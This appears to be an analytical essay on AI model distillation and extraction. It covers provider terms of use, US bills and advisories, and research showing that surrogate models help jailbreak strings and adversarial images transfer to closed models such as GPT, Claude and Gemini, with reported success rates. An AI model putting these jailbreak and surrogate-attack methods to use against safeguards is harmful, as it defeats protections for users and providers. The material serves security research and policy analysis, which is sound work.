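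Providers that defend training on the public's data as fair use are also in an awkward position when they try to stop others from training on theirs. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes Henderson and Lemley calling this hypocrisy. The inconsistency doesn't void a contract, but it gives a defendant an argument.

The case for enforcing the terms is that providers have few other legal tools against misuse. Henderson and Lemley accept that providers would have less protection without enforcement, but they would rather have legislatures than companies decide which uses of AI to restrict.

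### What the US government has done

US officials have treated distillation mainly as a way to copy capabilities. The joint advisory that the NSA, FBI and CISA published on September 8 accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies allege that the companies did this to train their own models, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but the agencies recognize distillation itself as a legitimate technique.

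A White House memorandum in April expressed similar concerns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that copying can strip away guardrails. The loss of guardrails is a safety concern, but it involves the copy's behavior, not attacks on the original.

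A bill in Congress could reach surrogate-building, apparently without intending to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) says nothing about adversarial examples. As introduced, it defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The other model doesn't have to compete with the original. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

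- it circumvents access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorized credentials;
- it violates terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model.

A foreign attacker who trained a surrogate through a false account could therefore fit the definition. An American could not be sanctioned as an attacker under the bill, because its sanctions apply to "entities of concern", which must be foreign. The bill also excludes any training that the provider's terms permit, so it would not cover a private classifier that fell within an OpenAI exception.

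Even where the definition fits, the enforcement measures are designed for companies. Officials may infer the purpose of queries from their volume, coordination between accounts, and their timing relative to the development of another model, but a surrogate built with a few hundred queries leaves little such evidence. The penalties are a place on a public list of attackers, possible trade restrictions through the Commerce Department's Entity List, and a freeze on property within US reach. These matter to a laboratory that needs American chips or customers, but hardly to an anonymous attacker with no property in the United States. Tom Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plans would frighten even the laboratories.

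The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43–0 in April. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the three China measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defense bill concern chips and chipmaking equipment.

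The government also does not appear to have sanctioned anyone for distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary on November 23, but CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* ties that decision to an investigation into Nvidia chips. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, the department's previous additions were in October 2025, before Anthropic disclosed the campaigns against Claude.

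Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced on October 22, would have NIST work with industry to define "AI distillation attacks" and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST already treats extraction as a possible step toward other attacks. If its definition included copies made for that purpose, the standards could ask providers to test whether adversarial examples still transfer, but there would be no reason to require this if the definition covered only copied capabilities.

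### What the bans cost researchers

A researcher testing whether attacks transfer to a closed model has to train a surrogate on the model's answers, as an attacker would. Papernot and colleagues did this with services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and Wallace and colleagues did it with commercial translation systems. Repeating the translation experiment on Gemini today could break Google's terms, because a translation model trained on Gemini's outputs might count as a competitor and would arguably replicate part of the service.

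Researchers are also easier to deter than attackers. They publish under their own names and depend on keeping their accounts, and their universities have assets and lawyers. Henderson and Lemley cite the chilling of good-faith research as a reason for courts to refuse to enforce many of these terms. But a term that no court would uphold can still deter people who don't know that or can't afford to find out. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that include voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

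Some terms leave room for research without mentioning it. Anthropic's ban on competing products has an exception for what it has "expressly approved", as the fuller text in its *K12 Terms* shows, but its separate ban on reverse engineering or duplicating the service has no such exception. OpenAI's 2023 exception for private classifiers applied to its ban on competing models but not to its ban on extraction. A researcher who relied on either exception could still face a claim under the same company's other ban.

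Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, wants Congress to add safe harbors for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing, which would protect people doing that work from penalties if they meet certain conditions. She also objects to basing federal sanctions on terms of service, which vary between companies and change often, and would instead limit the offense to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition would exclude researchers who open accounts honestly but could still cover attackers who use false ones.

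A statutory safe harbor of this kind would not stop a provider from closing a researcher's account, which would end the experiment, so researchers would also need the provider to promise not to ban them for approved tests. To keep attackers from using this exemption, the provider could require researchers to register in advance and limit their number of queries. A limit of a few thousand would allow tests on the scale of the published attacks on Amazon and Google but would be far too low for a large distillation campaign.

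## How much does an attacker gain from the provider's outputs?

Defenses against extraction can remove only what an attacker gains over the independent baseline, an attack whose surrogate never trained on the target's answers. Against closed vision-language models, such attacks already succeed in most attempts, which limits how much training on those answers can add. Against the safeguards of closed language models, the baseline success rate is lower, and there is some evidence that a surrogate trained on the target's answers does better.

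### Jailbreaks crafted on a ChatGPT imitator

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its provider trained it to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of open models to search for strings of text that make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. They optimized the strings on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers, and in one run also on Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested the strings on closed models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

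| Attacker's input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a string from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With a string from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna is, in a sense, a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Researchers had already found, with images, that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. Zou and colleagues suggested testing the idea by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way.

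Their own figures support the conjecture only weakly. With the string from Vicuna, GPT-3.5 complied about as often as GPT-4 and barely more often than PaLM 2, a Google model. But the PaLM 2 figure is inflated because the researchers drew eight answers from it for each request and counted a success if any complied, while they drew only one from each GPT and Claude model. If the eight answers were independent, PaLM 2's 31.7% would correspond to about 5% per answer, and GPT-3.5's rate would be clearly higher. Answers to the same request are not independent, so PaLM 2's single-answer rate is probably between 5% and 31.7%.

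Claude 1 is harder to fit to the conjecture. Adding Guanaco to the optimization raised the attack's success rate against it from 2.6% to 37.6%, although the researchers had not distilled Claude for that run. Optimizing on a wider mix of open models evidently helped a lot by itself. The researchers also optimized strings on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and those strings had the highest average success rate against a group of black-box models. But that average doesn't show whether Claude's outputs help in attacking Claude in particular.

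### Distilling on harmless answers

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the effect of distillation directly, using open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones. They began by measuring how similarly two models represent the same text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly. If $G$ is the full set of such pairs for one model and $G'$ the set for another, the similarity of the two models is

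$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

They compared 20 models in this way and ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each. Some dissimilar models shared many weaknesses, but no very similar pair had low transfer.

The researchers then deliberately made models more similar. They used three pairs, each with models from two different families: Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B learned from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B. In each pair, the surrogate trained on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests. The target never received a harmful request. The refusals were included because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a surrogate that refused nothing couldn't be used to find prompts that overcome refusals.

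The similarity between Gemma and its surrogate rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that for an average prompt, the two models went from sharing about 44 of the 100 nearest neighbors to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer in two ways. One test used the fixed library of 10,329 prompts. Let $\mu(p)$ be the average harmfulness score of the surrogate's answers to prompt $p$, from 0 to 1, and $\delta(p)$ the highest score among the target's answers. Transfer is the average of $\delta$ over the prompts that are strong on the surrogate:

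$$\frac{1}{|\bar A|}\sum_{p \in \bar A} \delta(p), \qquad \bar A = \{p : \mu(p) \ge \tau\}$$

In this test, distillation changes neither the prompts nor the target, so any gain comes from selecting prompts better. Suppose 10 of the 50 prompts that are strong on the original surrogate work on the target. If 20 of the 50 that are strong on the distilled surrogate work, the attacker's success rate has doubled without any new jailbreaks. In the other test, the researchers optimized new jailbreaks on each surrogate before and after distillation.

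Transfer rose in both tests, for all three pairs and at every strength threshold. The paper plots the rates but doesn't list the numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size, and a commercial target might behave differently. Two design choices may also exaggerate the gain. For the new jailbreaks, the researchers used the best checkpoint from each training run, which a real attacker would have to identify by trying several on the target. They also compared the distilled surrogate only with the same model before any fine-tuning. Comparing it with a surrogate fine-tuned on an unrelated model's answers would show how much of the gain came from the target's answers rather than from extra training of any kind.

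The 52,000 answers are more than three times the 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted on the two peak days of July's distillation campaign, so a provider might notice an attack on this scale. It couldn't identify the attack from individual queries, though, because they are ordinary instructions. Hiding the model's reasoning wouldn't prevent the attack, since the surrogate learns from the final answers.

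### Images crafted on open models alone

A vision-language model uses an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Attackers can download open encoders and alter a photograph until those encoders represent it much like a different picture they choose. If the closed model's encoder works similarly, the model describes the chosen picture instead of the photograph.

M-Attack, introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), did this with three versions of CLIP, an open model that matches images to captions. Each pixel could change by at most 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, about a fifth of the change used against MetaMind. A judge model scored how closely the closed model's description of the altered photograph matched its description of the chosen picture, and a score above 0.3 out of 1 counted as success. M-Attack succeeded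 on 95% of 100 images with GPT-4o, 95% with GPT-4.5, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. Reasoning models were no safer, and the attack succeeded on 94% of images with o1. The researchers suggest this is because such models reason in text and share their vision components with the ordinary versions.

AttackVLM, an older attack that uses one encoder at a time, never exceeded 2% on GPT-4o in the same test with any of M-Attack's three encoders. The increase from 2% to 95% came from combining the encoders and crafting the images better, and required no further information about GPT-4o.

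Methods for crafting adversarial images have kept improving. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raised the success threshold to 0.5 and compared M-Attack with its own PRAF-Attack, which uses five open encoders, on 1,000 pairs of images. For an attacker who already has PRAF-Attack, the target's answers could raise the success rate by at most the difference between PRAF-Attack's rate and 100%.

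| Target | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack | Most that the target's answers could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% | 39.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% | 18.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% | 29.8 points |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% | 30.8 points |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% | 23.5 points |

A perfect anti-extraction defense would not change any of the rates in the PRAF-Attack column. Switching from M-Attack to PRAF-Attack raised the rates by 24 to 42 points. On four of the six targets, that is more than the provider's outputs could still add.

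The size of the alteration might explain the success of some of the attacks on digits and clothing, but it doesn't explain these rates. The attacker has to make the model describe one particular picture, and two older attacks did this at most 1% of the time under the same pixel limit. The images work because the open encoders and the closed models have learned to process images in similar ways. The same encoders also work against every provider. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that five recent attacks use the same two versions of CLIP. Its own attack queries the closed models only after the images are finished.

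The newest figures, from October 2026, are for the attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which averaged 66.7% over GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same models. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the figure rose from 25.0% to 55.7%.

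Newer models aren't reliably harder to attack. PRAF-Attack did much worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o but better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an older attack crafted on the open model ALBEF succeeded about 69% of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time against two small GPT-5 models.

Altered images can also carry jailbreaks. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 52.3% and 68.9% on two platforms, one of them Gemini. Matching CLIP's features to a target succeeded 18.2% of the time on average across three benchmarks, against 60.0% for the full method, so here too most of the success came from how the images were crafted. Image jailbreaks may be less reliable than this, because a 2024 study cited by Angell and colleagues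 failed to find any that transferred between vision-language models.

### Where the baseline is lower

These high rates depend on how much the attacker may change the image. M-Attack's success fell steeply under tighter limits.

| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

A stricter definition of success also lowers the rate. Even with the largest change to the image, the descriptions contained every keyword for the chosen picture only 13% of the time on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 2.0 and 3% on Claude 3.5. An attacker who needs a nearly invisible change, or a description that matches the chosen picture in every detail, therefore has much more to gain from a surrogate trained on the target's own answers.

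It is unclear whether such a surrogate would deliver the gain. M-Attack and PRAF-Attack don't use one, and few studies seem to distill a closed vision-language model in order to attack it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes a related attack that uses models' responses to guide the crafting of adversarial images. In one of its examples, three closed models mentioned elephants when describing an altered photograph of a pizza. Defenses that make answers less useful as training data may do little against an attacker who uses the answers only to guide the crafting.

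Text jailbreaks start from a lower baseline than image attacks. *JailBound* (2026) crafted jailbreaks on the open model Qwen2.5-14B and sent them to closed models. Averaged over its two methods, the jailbreaks succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. A better surrogate could therefore add up to 52 to 83 percentage points, depending on the model, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that distillation would provide some of that gain.

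The difference between images and text makes sense if companies use broadly similar pictures to train their models to recognize objects, but use their own examples and rules to train them to refuse requests. An open encoder would then be a better guide to how a closed model represents images than an open chatbot would be to which requests it refuses. This is only an inference, because the image and text attacks also differ in method and scoring.

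### Open models from the target's own company

Some companies publish models related to the ones they sell. Google describes Gemma, its family of open models, as based on the research and technology behind Gemini. An attacker who wants a surrogate for Gemini can download Gemma instead of querying Gemini to build one.

A control experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests why this might work. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity. They point out that small models in a family are often distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data. If Gemma is related to Gemini in that way, Google has already done part of the attacker's work. *JailBound* offers some support from open models, since Qwen3.5-9B was among the most susceptible targets for jailbreaks crafted on Qwen2.5-14B, but so were OpenChat and versions of Vicuna, which come from other families.

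Nobody outside Google can compute the similarity between Gemma and Gemini, because it requires Gemini's internal representations. Without that access, a researcher could still measure how often jailbreaks transfer by crafting one set on Gemma and another on an unrelated open model of about the same size, then sending both to Gemini. If the jailbreaks from Gemma worked much better, restricting Gemini's outputs would protect less than Google might expect.

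### What the attacker already has

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues asked how much of a stolen model's quality comes from the target and how much from the attacker's own resources. They gave simulated attackers different shares of the target's training data and trained three surrogates for each share: one on the target's full scores, one on its top labels, and one on the true labels, which require no queries to the target.

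The three surrogates were almost equally accurate and, with 30% of the training data, learned at about the same speed. The amount of data mattered far more than the source of the labels. On CIFAR-10, where the target's accuracy was 95.54%, an attacker with 10% of the training data reached 79.21% and one with half of it reached 92.09%. On a language task, where the target's accuracy was 83.64%, attackers with the same shares of the data reached 77.85% and 81.94%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that, for an attacker with good data, the target is only a source of labels and may not be the cheapest one.

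Their cost estimate supports the same conclusion. Commercial services would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. One attack that generates its own images needs 20 million queries, so it would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At the $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries that image-classification services charged in 2018, the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

Attackers can also use pretraining. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) extracted a 256-class object classifier whose accuracy was 78.4%. A surrogate pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.1%, while surrogates that were apparently not pretrained reached only 20% to 24%. One of these had a budget of 100,000 queries, ten times that of the pretrained surrogate.

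Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, not transfer, so their results don't settle the question for surrogate-based attacks. In digit experiments, Zhou and colleagues compared surrogates with an independent model trained on the target's entire training set. Compared with attacks from the independent model, attacks from surrogates trained on the target's probabilities transferred better, but those from surrogates trained on hard labels usually transferred worse. Probabilities can therefore help even an attacker with excellent data, while hard labels may add nothing.

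That distinction may explain why *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, takes a more favorable view of extraction, arguing that it can "significantly boost" such attacks by providing better surrogates. But *SoK* also notes that an attacker with enough data of the right kind can train useful models without the target.

### Narrow classifiers and unusual labels

An attacker probably gains most from the provider's outputs when no public model has learned the same task and the attacker has little relevant data. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, for example, adding queries with other kinds of images improved an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data by up to 50%, but improved one with half the data by at most 1.4%.

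A marketplace might use a classifier to flag listings that its lawyers consider risky. A public model can recognize the objects in a listing but was not trained on the lawyers' decisions, so its gradient may be mostly unrelated to the classifier's. If, for illustration, an independent surrogate achieved 10% transfer and one trained on the classifier's answers achieved 60%, a defense that cut the second figure to 20% would remove 80% of the gain from those answers and most of the attacker's success. On Claude 4.7, by contrast, even a perfect defense would leave PRAF-Attack at 76.5%.

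There is little direct evidence for this case. Attacks built on Wallace and colleagues' translation surrogate transferred at well above the 11.5% baseline, but translation is a common task. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* argues that extraction is more likely, and more serious, for commercial tasks with confidential training data, but it tests ordinary image classification to allow comparison with earlier work. Other well-known experiments used digits, road signs and product reviews, for which anyone can find public data. A useful test would compare a surrogate trained on the outputs of a classifier with private labels to the best surrogate an outsider could build from public material.

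Safety filters may be the most important example of a narrow classifier. Angell and colleagues conclude that providers should put safeguards in separate classifiers outside the model, because distillation on harmless answers can expose the model's weaknesses. A separate filter has its own decision boundary, which an attacker can't learn from the model's harmless answers. Bans and charges for blocked requests can make a filter expensive to map, so they could reduce transfer more here than for image attacks on a general model. The advantage shrinks if an outsider can train a similar filter on public examples of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues are pessimistic about filters in general, because detectors of adversarial images have failed once attackers targeted the detector and the model together.
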